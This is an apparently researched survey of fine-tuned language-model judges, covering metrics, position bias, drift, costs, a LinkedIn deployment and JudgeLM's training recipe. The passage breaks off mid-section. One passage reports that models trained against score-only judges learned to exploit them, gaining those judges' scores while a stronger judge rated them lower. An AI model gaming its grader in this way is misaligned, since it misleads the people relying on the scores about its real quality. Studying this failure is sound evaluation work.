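# Fine-tuned language models as judges of open-ended answers: training, back-testing and drift

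## What a judge model does and why fixed benchmarks are not enough

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that grades the answers of other models. It takes a question and one or more free-form answers and returns a score or a choice, often with a short explanation. Developers use judges to compare models before release, to monitor models in service and to supply the reward in training. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that works from written instructions alone. A fine-tuned judge is a model, usually a small one, that has been trained further on examples of judging. The generator is the model whose answers the judge grades.

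Judges came into use because the older automatic ways of marking, multiple-choice tests and word-overlap scores, work badly on open-ended answers.

### Where multiple choice and word overlap go wrong

A multiple-choice test is easy to mark because a program only has to compare letters with a key. But it measures whether a model can tell the right option from the wrong ones, which a model can sometimes do without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option from the options alone. It got 39% right on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test with four options per question, compared with 25% by chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version expanded to ten options with help from GPT-4 Turbo, it got 41%, compared with 10% by chance.

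A model that sees the question doesn't have to use such shortcuts. Still, Chandak and colleagues found little agreement between a model's marks on multiple-choice and free-answer versions of the same competition mathematics problems, where a program can check the free answers. Agreement was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In most of the mismatches, the model was marked right in multiple choice but wrong when it had to produce its own answer.

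Multiple-choice tests also miss much of what users care about. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the base model LLaMA-7B with a version trained on about 3,000 good conversations. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended two-turn questions, the average score given by GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10.

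Word-overlap scores accept free text and compare it with a reference answer, a known good answer written in advance. ROUGE-1, for example, counts the single words they share. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows how this can fail, using a question that asks how many albums a band with two releases would have produced if it had made two more. One model answered "4", and another broke off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The reference is a full sentence that ends in "four albums".

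The correct answer, "4", gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.00 because the reference spells the number as a word. The unfinished sentence gets 0.30, the harmonic mean of its precision (4/4) and recall (4/23), because all four of its words occur in the 23-word reference. BERTScore and BLEURT, which use neural networks to compare meaning, also score the unfinished sentence higher. JudgeLM, the fine-tuned judge that Zhu and colleagues built, gave the correct answer a 10 and the unfinished sentence a 1.

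One example picked by the makers of a rival method is weak evidence, but the problem is general. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores of this kind tend to correlate poorly with people's ratings in summarization.

### From GPT-4 to fine-tuned judges

Prompted judging became popular in 2023 with GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people.

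Relying on GPT-4 meant sending data to an outside company and depending on a model that the company could change. Several groups therefore trained open models to do the job. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, set four of the early ones side by side:

| Judge | Base model | Source of the training verdicts | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
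| PandaLM | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | the better of two answers |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | GPT-4 | a score for each of two answers |
| Auto-J | LLaMA 2 Chat | people | the better of two answers, or a score for one |
| Prometheus | LLaMA 2 Chat | GPT-4 | a score for one answer |

PandaLM, JudgeLM and Prometheus are distilled judges, meaning that they learned from the verdicts of a stronger model, the teacher.

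Prompted judges have improved a great deal since then. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, with one answer in each pair correct and the other subtly wrong, and found that GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 prompted judges on the same benchmark in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 96% of the labels and GPT-4o matched 67%.

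### Pairwise, pointwise and reference-guided judging

A judge model can work pairwise, choosing the better of two answers, such as two summaries of a report, or pointwise, scoring each answer on its own, for example 7 out of 10. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 50 models pairwise takes 1,225 comparisons per question, against 50 pointwise scores. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores can miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes.

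Either kind of judge can also work with a reference answer. In the album question, a judge given the reference only has to decide whether "4" and "four albums" mean the same thing, and does not have to solve the problem itself. On the competition mathematics, Chandak and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, had a chance-corrected agreement with the true marks of 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 0.97 with the reference. A small judge may therefore be enough for questions with a known answer, but many open-ended requests, such as a travel blog post, have no single right answer to supply.

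### Measuring a judge

Agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. If a judge model and a person pick the same winner in 85 of 100 pairs, their agreement is 85%. The figure means little unless we know whose verdicts the model's were compared with. JudgeLM's main reported agreement, over 90%, is with its teacher, GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues compare it with the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench, but a faithful copy of GPT-4 would repeat GPT-4's mistakes and still score above 90%.

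Agreement also rises when one verdict is much more common than the others. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are acceptable. A judge that passes everything then agrees with a careful grader 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two parties agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each verdict. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0.

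Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench goes with a kappa of only about 0.48. Ties probably explain some of that gap, since the 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie. With only two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Even so, agreement alone makes judges look better than they are.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt, such as by picking whichever comes first. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with pairs of nearly identical answers, which is a hard test. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases when the two answers were swapped, and Claude-v1 did so in 24%.

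Position bias has shrunk in many recent models but has not disappeared. Norman and colleagues measured how far the win rate of one position strays from one half, and found values from 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B). That statistic can understate how often order changes a judge's preference, because flips towards the first answer cancel flips towards the second. *CodeHOI* (2026), a study of models that write code to animate hands and objects, counted every flip. Swapping the order changed the preference of four current judges in 11.7 to 20.0% of pairs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of that range.

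Consistent accuracy deals with position bias by asking for the right verdict in both orders. If a judge is right both ways on 60 of 100 pairs and right one way on another 30, it scores 60%. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, define it as

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{V}(x) = V^*(x) \;\wedge\; \hat{V}(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\right]$$

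where $P$ is the set of test pairs, $x$ is a question with two answers, $\bar{x}$ is the same item with the answers swapped, $\hat{V}$ is the judge's verdict and $V^*$ the correct one. The bracket counts 1 if both verdicts are right and 0 otherwise.

A judge that flips a coin each time is right in the first order with probability 1/2 and in the second with probability 1/2, so it scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. Other judges that know nothing about the answers' quality score differently:

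| Judge | Accuracy in one order, on average | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer, where length has nothing to do with quality | 50% | 50% |

A score between 25% and 50% may therefore reflect how consistently a model judges more than how accurately. The 8-billion-parameter models that Singh and colleagues tested before any training scored about 26 to 34%. OpenAI's o1, the best judge that Xu and colleagues tried on answers drawn from supplied documents, reached 55.3%.

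Scores from different papers are not always directly comparable, because the rules for ties vary. Tan and colleagues count a judgment as correct if the better answer wins in one presentation order and ties in the other, while Zheng and colleagues record a tie when the two orders produce contradictory verdicts.

### Three levels of judgment

Someone who runs a judge at scale usually has three sources of verdicts to draw on, and they differ greatly in cost.

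The fine-tuned judge is the cheapest option. JudgeLM's smallest version grades 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors. A fine-tuned judge is reliable for bulk grading of answers that resemble its training examples, but not for much else. Huang and colleagues found that the smallest JudgeLM was 82% accurate on JudgeLM's own test set, where GPT-4 was 84% accurate. On MT-Bench's multi-turn conversations, the smallest JudgeLM scored 49% and GPT-4 scored 67%.

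A stronger judge is a more capable and more expensive model than the cheap judge. It is usually a prompted model and may or may not be the teacher. It handles unfamiliar questions, new grading instructions and cases where the cheap judge's verdict is uncertain. It is also used in back-tests, which compare the cheap judge's verdicts with those of a stronger judge or of people on the same items.

People are the slowest and most expensive level. They decide what counts as a good answer and check a sample of both models' output.

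People also disagree with each other, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard too. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The model judge matched the most common label more often when more of the five had chosen it. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, blind reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same answer were about 24 raw points apart. The most lenient model judges gave marks 6 to 18 points above the human average.

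Judges and people sometimes disagree because the question is hard to grade. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Its finest-grained label records what happened to the model's original claim. On that label, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.54, and the judge agreed with a person at 0.52. A team that saw only the 0.52 might blame the judge for disagreement that comes mostly from the difficulty of the distinction.

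People can misjudge answers to hard technical questions. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers short of time may favour an answer that is longer or merely sounds plausible, which is why JudgeBench takes its labels from questions with checkable solutions. When Zheng and colleagues showed expert labellers on MT-Bench a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, the labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. In some cases they may have deferred to a fluent explanation, but in others they must have noticed their own mistakes.

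### Drift

A judge that did well in a back-test in January may grade badly by June. Drift is a change over time in how well a judge's scores match the intended standard. Input drift occurs when new kinds of answers, questions or users reach an unchanged judge, as when a judge trained on answers from last year's generators has to grade answers from this year's. Singh and colleagues separate new answers from new questions and find that fine-tuned judges lose accuracy on both. Version shift is a change in scores caused by replacing or updating the judge, as when a provider swaps the model behind its service and the same answers average 7.6 instead of 7.1. Zhu and colleagues gave "volatile API model transitions" as one reason for training one's own judge. Keeping the weights, prompt and settings fixed prevents version shift but not input drift.

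## Deciding whether to train a judge or prompt a stronger model

Prompting a strong model is the easier way to start. A team needs only written instructions and access to the model, and it can revise the instructions within hours. Training a judge usually takes thousands of graded examples, and it is worth the effort only if the judge will grade many similar items.

### Cost, speed and privacy

A prompted judge is cheap unless it has to grade a large volume of items. *How2Everything* (2026), a project that distilled GPT-5 into an 8-billion-parameter judge, reports that grading 7,000 items with GPT-5 cost about \$15. A team that compares a few models each month can ignore that cost, but grading ten million items a day at the same rate would cost about \$21,000 daily.

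Speed matters most when another process has to wait for the grades, as in reinforcement learning, where the model in training produces answers continuously. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter judge that generates its verdicts as text with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training the probe took 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o, at a cost of about \$2.43. The probe took 2.3 hours to judge what took the larger judge 25, and the model trained on the probe's grades scored higher on a science benchmark (0.643 against 0.594). GPT-4o also marked that benchmark, which may have favoured the probe because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels.

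A prompted judge doesn't have to be a frontier model, though. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared cheap and expensive prompted judges with human marks on 200 proofs. On pass-or-fail grading, three cheap systems were no worse than either frontier model, within a margin of five points, and cost ten to a hundred times less. The frontier models were better at finer grading, where their scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.72 with the human scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges.

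A team that needs to keep its data in-house can run an open model with a good prompt on its own machines instead of training a judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 agreed with the reference verdicts 89.6% of the time across eight benchmarks, without any training as a judge. Qwen3-4B reached 87.8%. The choice of model matters, because Qwen 2.5 judges exceeded 90% on mathematics but fell below 65% on general reasoning.

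### Why it helps to hold the weights

Reproducibility also depends on who holds the weights, as the history of GPT-judge shows. GPT-judge was one of the earliest fine-tuned judges, a version of GPT-3 trained to decide whether an answer is true. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced it alongside a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-judge predicted human labels with 90 to 96% accuracy. Its accuracy was also high on unfamiliar answers, at 90% for those from UnifiedQA, a family of models that write very differently from the GPT models in the training data, and 89.5% for those written by people.

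GPT-judge ran on OpenAI's servers. Other researchers made their own copies by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service with the released training data, as *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes. *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response* (2023) reports doing the same with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, as the base model.

OpenAI then announced that developers who wanted to keep using their fine-tuned GPT-3 models after 4 January 2024 would have to train replacements on newer base models. A company email, which a user posted on OpenAI's forum under the title *Old models are already gone*, lists Curie among the models being shut down. *TruthFlow* (2025) cites the shutdown as its reason for prompting GPT-4 as a judge instead.

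The training data is still available, so anyone can build a similar judge. But nobody outside OpenAI can run the original on new answers, so it is hard to tell whether a change in scores since 2023 comes from the models being tested or from the new judge.

According to OpenAI's current retirement schedule, a fine-tuned model shuts down together with its base model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on the self-serve platform. A prompted judge can also lose its model. GPT-5 and o3 both shut down on 11 December 2026, although some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that. A team that has downloaded an open model's weights can keep running its judge for as long as it likes.

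### A distilled judge at LinkedIn

*SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a distilled judge that LinkedIn uses to check its job search and people search. Given a query such as "entry level data analyst" and a job posting, the judge returns a grade from 0 to 4. It grades search results rather than open-ended written answers, but the task is similar because the judge has to compare free text with a written standard.

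The team began with the teacher, OpenAI's o3, and wrote a grading policy that splits relevance into attributes such as job title, company and location. o3 scores each attribute, and a weighted formula turns the scores into a grade. Experts from the product team graded a few hundred examples by hand, and the team studied the cases where o3 disagreed with them. Sometimes the policy was vague and needed rewriting. In other cases o3 had found evidence the experts had overlooked deep in a long profile, and the team corrected the human label.

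In people search, four rounds of such changes raised the kappa between o3 and the experts from 0.67 to 0.77. The first 0.04 of the rise came from corrections to the human labels, so not all of it reflects better judging by o3.

Next, o3 graded a large sample of real search traffic, plus some longer natural-language queries that the team wanted the new search to handle. Most of the grades were high, so the team added examples of the rarer grades, which brought the training set to 312,000 examples. The team then trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on this set, and that model now produces tens of millions of grades a day.

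A grade from o3 costs 92 times as much as one from the distilled judge, and a grade from a person costs at least 154 times as much. The human figure assumes the lowest rates on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with no qualifications required. The experts who set LinkedIn's standard would presumably cost much more.

These are costs per grade, and the cost of building the judge comes on top. If $L$ is the number of training examples that the teacher labels, $c_T$ and $c_S$ are the costs of one grade from the teacher and from the distilled judge, and $F$ covers everything else (staff, computing and testing), training saves money once the number of items to grade, $N$, satisfies

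$$N > \frac{L\,c_T + F}{c_T - c_S}$$

With LinkedIn's figures and $F$ set to zero, the threshold is about 315,000 grades. LinkedIn passes it in under an hour at ten million grades a day. A team grading 5,000 items a month would need more than five years to recover the cost of a training set that large, and longer once $F$ is included.

Le and colleagues checked quality with linear weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement of three grades more than a disagreement of one:

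| Who is compared | Job search | People search |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| o3 with experts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Distilled judge with experts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Distillation lowered agreement by about 0.04 in each product. The figures for all the models may be slightly too high, because the team used the same small expert set to adjust the policy and to measure agreement.

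The judge has also caught problems in practice. During one production incident, its grades showed a 40% weekly rise in poor matches among the top ten results, while the closest measure based on user behaviour barely changed. Before another release, the grades showed a 16% drop in good results for queries about companies.

LinkedIn also trained an even smaller model on the distilled judge's grades and used it to filter job alerts. The number of daily users rose by 0.12% and 0.13% in two successive trials. Relevance scores also improved, but they came from the same judge. The rise in daily users is better evidence because it was measured without the judge.

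### Programs as judges

A third option is to have a language model write programs that do the routine grading. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) describes one such system, PAJAMA, in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 short Python programs that each score an answer by some criterion. A program for logical coherence might measure how much the vocabulary changes from one part of the answer to the next. The system tests the programs on 500 labelled pairs, keeps fewer than twenty and combines their votes. Writing the programs costs about \$7 per dataset, and running them costs almost nothing.

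PAJAMA's programs picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time across five collections of answer pairs. They were about as accurate as a prompted OLMo-2-13B model and had 47 times its throughput. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on reached 85.7% but judged only one pair every ten seconds. PAJAMA can also pass uncertain pairs to a language model.

Each program scores one answer at a time, so swapping the order of two answers never changes the verdict. But adding formatting such as emojis and markdown to an answer changed 23% of the programs' verdicts, a higher rate than for any of the nine language models in the same test. After a coding agent removed the programs' bonuses for features such as bullet points and numbered lists, the rate fell to 14%.

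On pairs from Prometheus's data, just eight programs reached 88.8%. Simple programs can't check most facts, so this score suggests that superficial features predict many of the preferred answers. A judge trained on such data could learn to rely on the same features.

### The 2024 case against fine-tuned judges

Huang and colleagues found signs of exactly that in their 2024 study. They ran each of the four early fine-tuned judges on the others' test sets:

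| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The worst results came from a change of format. Prometheus was trained to score single answers, and it chose correctly between two answers on only 25% of JudgeLM's pairs. When it scored each answer separately and the higher score decided the winner, it was right on 54%. Judges did better on other people's data when the format matched their training, and Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. All four judges trailed GPT-4 by more than 11 points on MT-Bench's multi-turn conversations, which none of them had been trained for.

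The LLMBar benchmark tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows the instruction. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. JudgeLM-7B chose the right answer in 23 to 47% of these pairs, depending on the set, and GPT-4 did so in 64 to 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so JudgeLM-7B tended to prefer the answer that looked better.

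The fine-tuned judges also responded poorly to new instructions. Auto-J scored 58.3% on a test of factual accuracy with a prompt about facts, and 59.6% with its usual general prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their old output format when instructed to reason before giving a verdict. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test set from 82% to 69%.

Huang and colleagues then trained a DeBERTa classifier on each judge's data. DeBERTa is about 20 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter judges and outputs a label or score rather than text. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, compared with JudgeLM's 82.4%, and it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test set. It did much worse only on Auto-J's test set, where many items were probably too long for it. On JudgeLM's test set, DeBERTa's verdicts also matched those of a language model trained on the same data (an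 F1 score of 83) far more closely than either model's verdicts matched GPT-4's (65).

They concluded that a fine-tuned judge is a task-specific classifier. It has learned which text features go with which verdicts in one dataset, and in the process has lost much of its ability to follow instructions. The DeBERTa result doesn't prove this by itself, because two models can reach similar verdicts in different ways, but the explanation is more convincing because the judges also ignored instructions. They still saw a use for such judges, and proposed sending GPT-4 the half of the items on which the judge was least confident.

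### How newer fine-tuned judges compare

The four judges in that study were built on base models from 2023, and most were trained on a single format. Developers now train judges on many kinds of task and often use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that leads to the right verdict.

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) trained judges of 8 and 20 billion parameters on a broad mix of tasks and reported that the smaller one rivals larger specialised judges. Fine-tuning can also make a judge more consistent, though the effect varies. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judge had half the inconsistency score of its base model, while another improved by only 14%.

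In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on records of several models debating which answer was better. It scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, compared with 65.8% for Skywork-Critic-70B, the best older fine-tuned judge in their comparison, and 67.1% for a general 70-billion-parameter reasoning model. The new judge was right in both answer orders on 68% of pairs, compared with 55% for Skywork-Critic-70B and 53% for the reasoning model.

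That comparison left out the frontier models. Norman and colleagues measured 96% for Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that the gap is still wide, although the two studies may not have used the same pairs.

Other 2026 benchmarks compared frontier models with fine-tuned judges. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) used 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) measured how well judges rank answers by whether they follow instructions.

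| Benchmark | Measure | Best prompted judge | Best fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LegalRewardBench* | accuracy, average of both orders | Claude Opus 4.7, 86.9% | Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM, 78.3% |
| *FormalRewardBench* | consistent accuracy | Claude Opus 4.5, 59.8% | Selene-1-70B, 44.4% |
| *IF-RewardBench* | rank correlation (people: 0.755) | Gemini 3 Pro, 0.609 | none above 0.2 |

Part of the gap comes from model size. On the legal questions, a prompted Qwen3-8B scored 75.7%, and the best fine-tuned judge, which is the same size, scored less than three points higher. Reference answers made a bigger difference, raising a prompted Qwen3-14B's score from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 without them.

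Fine-tuned judges can outperform a large proprietary model. On the Lean proofs, Selene-1-70B and a 7-billion-parameter judge called Con-J both scored higher than GPT-5.2, which scored 39.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the incorrect proofs, which may have raised or lowered its own score as a judge.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how far the benefits of training carry over to other data. Its model is designed differently from judges that generate text, and was weaker than text-generating judges of the same size. Training raised its accuracy from 62% to 76% on new items from the same source as the training data, but on four public benchmarks the change ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 6.0.

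Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, concluded that specialised judges are suitable only for the tasks they specialise in. They compared five specialised models with a prompted Qwen2.5 7B on eight tasks, such as spotting illegal advice, leaked personal information or text that could harm a brand. All five did worse than Qwen on average, but Granite 3 Guardian, a safety filter, did better in four of the six categories it was designed for.

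The test had only 534 items, all labelled by one person. Four of the five models were safety filters not built to follow custom criteria. The fifth, Prometheus 2, accepts custom criteria but beat the prompted model only at detecting personal information. The test's yes-or-no format differs from the format Prometheus 2 was trained on, which may partly explain this result.

The 2024 conclusion therefore still holds, but less strongly. On tasks outside their training data, the best fine-tuned judges can now compete with general models of their own size, and sometimes with larger ones, but they still trail the best frontier models by a wide margin. That gap may not matter much for a single, well-defined task, and a little extra training can help. Qian and colleagues raised their judge's JudgeBench score from 74.5% to 77.9% with at most 500 examples from related data.

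### Which judge to start with

| Situation | Starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand grades a month, or criteria that keep changing | Prompted frontier model | Training would cost more than it saves |
| Many different kinds of task | Prompted frontier model | Fine-tuned judges lose accuracy on unfamiliar tasks |
| Private data and moderate volume | Prompted open model on one's own machines | Data and weights stay in-house, with no training needed |
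| Questions with known answers | Small prompted model with reference answers | References can help more than training |
| Millions of grades on one stable task | Distilled judge with open weights | Each grade is far cheaper, and the judge can't be withdrawn |
| Very high volume and criteria that code can measure | Programs, with a language model for uncertain cases | Programs are fastest but miss most factual errors |

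## Training a judge on a stronger model's verdicts

The basic way to build a distilled judge is to collect questions, have several models answer them, have a stronger model grade the answers, and train a smaller model to give the same grades. JudgeLM followed these steps in 2023 and measured the effect of each choice unusually thoroughly. Later methods mostly change what the small model learns from the grades.

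### How JudgeLM's makers built the training data

Zhu and colleagues began with 105,000 tasks from four public collections, including ShareGPT, a set of conversations between users and ChatGPT. Each task came with a reference answer, and the team used scripts to remove tasks whose reference was plainly wrong, irrelevant or harmful. Eleven open models, including LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, then answered the tasks. For each task, the team drew two answers at random from a pool containing the models' answers and the reference.

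GPT-4 graded every pair of answers twice, once with the reference in the prompt and once without. Each time it scored both answers out of 10 and gave its reasons. For most pairs, the scores changed when the prompt included the reference.

The researchers used 100,000 tasks for training and kept 5,000 for validation. They chose winners on the validation tasks themselves, without seeing GPT-4's verdicts, and compared their choices with GPT-4's. The GPT-4 labels cost about \$4,000, or four cents per training task. The dataset is for academic research only, because OpenAI's terms prohibit using its models' output to develop competing models. A company that plans to distil a commercial model should check the provider's terms before it pays for labels.

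Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of Vicuna, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights so that the teacher's output becomes more likely, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt with the question and the two answers, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of GPT-4's judgment, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token.

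Training on these verdicts also teaches the model the output format. Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the validation questions before training, but no version of JudgeLM failed on any after it.

### Scores first, reasons afterwards

JudgeLM writes the two scores before its reasons. A program can read the scores, declare the higher one the winner (or a tie) and stop the model there. Most of a judge's time goes on writing the explanation, so stopping early saves a great deal. These are the times the 7-billion-parameter version took to judge 5,000 pairs:

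| Hardware | Scores and reasons | Scores only |
|---|---|---|
| One A100 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Eight A100s | 50 minutes | 3 minutes |

With eight A100s and scores only, the 13-billion-parameter version took 5 minutes. The 33-billion-parameter version took 15, partly because each copy needs two processors.

The drawback is that the reasons can't affect scores the model has already written. The reasons may read well and still have little to do with why one answer scored higher.

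Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that explains its verdict before giving it. Its agreement with GPT-4 was almost the same (75.5% against 75.9%), and its consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped, rose only from 73.5% to 74.4%. They kept the verdict-first order, which was faster.

Newer models gain much more from reasoning before they judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models as prompted judges with their "thinking" mode on and off. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation. On the reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 77% to 96%. Consistency after a swap also rose, from 83% to 91%.

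Most of the difference probably comes from Qwen 3's earlier training to reason at length, which Vicuna lacked. On safety questions, however, a detailed grading guide without thinking reached 95%, compared with 88% for thinking. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on both the safety questions and the hardest chat questions even when it reasoned first.

The figure of 1.8 times also understates the delay, because a model can read a long prompt all at once but has to write its reasoning token by token.

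Judges that output only a score are fast, which makes them attractive for reinforcement learning, but the model in training can learn to exploit them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on a stronger judge's preferences and then used to supply rewards. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the models trained against them earned steadily higher scores from those judges, while their scores from the stronger judge began to fall.

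### Three ways to reduce bias during training

Zhu and colleagues added three techniques to the basic recipe and tested them on the smallest model with 3,500 training examples.

Swap augmentation is meant to reduce position bias by adding a copy of each training example with the two answers and their scores in the opposite order. The copies need no new labels from GPT-4. With the copies, consistency rose from 73.5% to 78.9%, and agreement with GPT-4 rose from 75.9% to 76.5%. Without them, the model needed about 10,000 examples to become that consistent.

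Reference support is meant to reduce what Zhu and colleagues call knowledge bias, which arises when a judge doesn't know the relevant facts and has to guess. The judge is trained with a reference answer in its prompt, on verdicts GPT-4 gave when it could also see the reference. Agreement with GPT-4 rose to 80.2% and consistency to 81.2%. GPT-4's verdicts may also be easier to predict when it has a reference, so some of the increase may not reflect improvement in the judge. An operator can later change which answers the judge rates higher by supplying a different reference, without retraining.

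Reference drop targets format bias, the tendency to work well only with the prompt format used in training. It randomly removes the reference from some training examples and uses GPT-4's verdict without a reference for those. Agreement with GPT-4 was as follows:

| Training examples | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| No references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| All with references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
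| Some with references (reference drop) | 76.9% | 80.4% |

The judge trained without references did worse when given one, even though it then had more information, and its consistency fell to 67.8%. Zhu and colleagues' figures show hardly any loss for a judge trained with references and then used without them, although they describe format bias as a problem in both directions.

### Model size and amount of data

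The next table gives agreement with GPT-4 for versions of JudgeLM trained without any of the three techniques:

| Training examples | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.9% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| 10,000 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| 30,000 | 81.4% | 84.4% | 88.8% |
| 100,000 | 83.7% | 85.9% | 90.1% |

The largest model, trained on 3,500 examples, did better than the smallest, trained on 100,000. At four cents per label, 3,500 labels would cost \$140 and 100,000 would cost \$4,000. However, a team pays for labels only once, while the larger model takes five times as long to grade every batch. If the judge will grade many answers, it may be cheaper to buy more labels and train a small model.

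JudgeLM's best-known figure, agreement above 90%, comes from this table, so it was measured on a judge without the three techniques. With all three, the largest model's agreement was 89.0%, but its consistency rose from 87.9% to 91.4%. The smallest model's agreement fell by 2.6 points and its consistency rose by one point.

Agreement with GPT-4 can fall without the judging getting worse. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 14% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, so a judge less affected by order will sometimes disagree with it for good reason. Two prompt formats may also have been too hard for the smallest model to learn at once. A team that looked only at agreement with GPT-4 would probably have rejected the techniques.

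### Learning from correct and incorrect judgments

JudgeLM's training treats all of GPT-4's verdicts as correct. When the questions have known answers, a team can check the stronger model's verdicts before training a judge on them.

Singh and colleagues used an answer key to filter GPT-4o's judgments on competition mathematics and exam questions. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers, one correct and one incorrect, several times. For supervised fine-tuning, they used only the judgments that agreed with the answer key, along with GPT-4o's reasoning for them.

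Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, also makes use of the incorrect judgments. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. For a judge, the loss is

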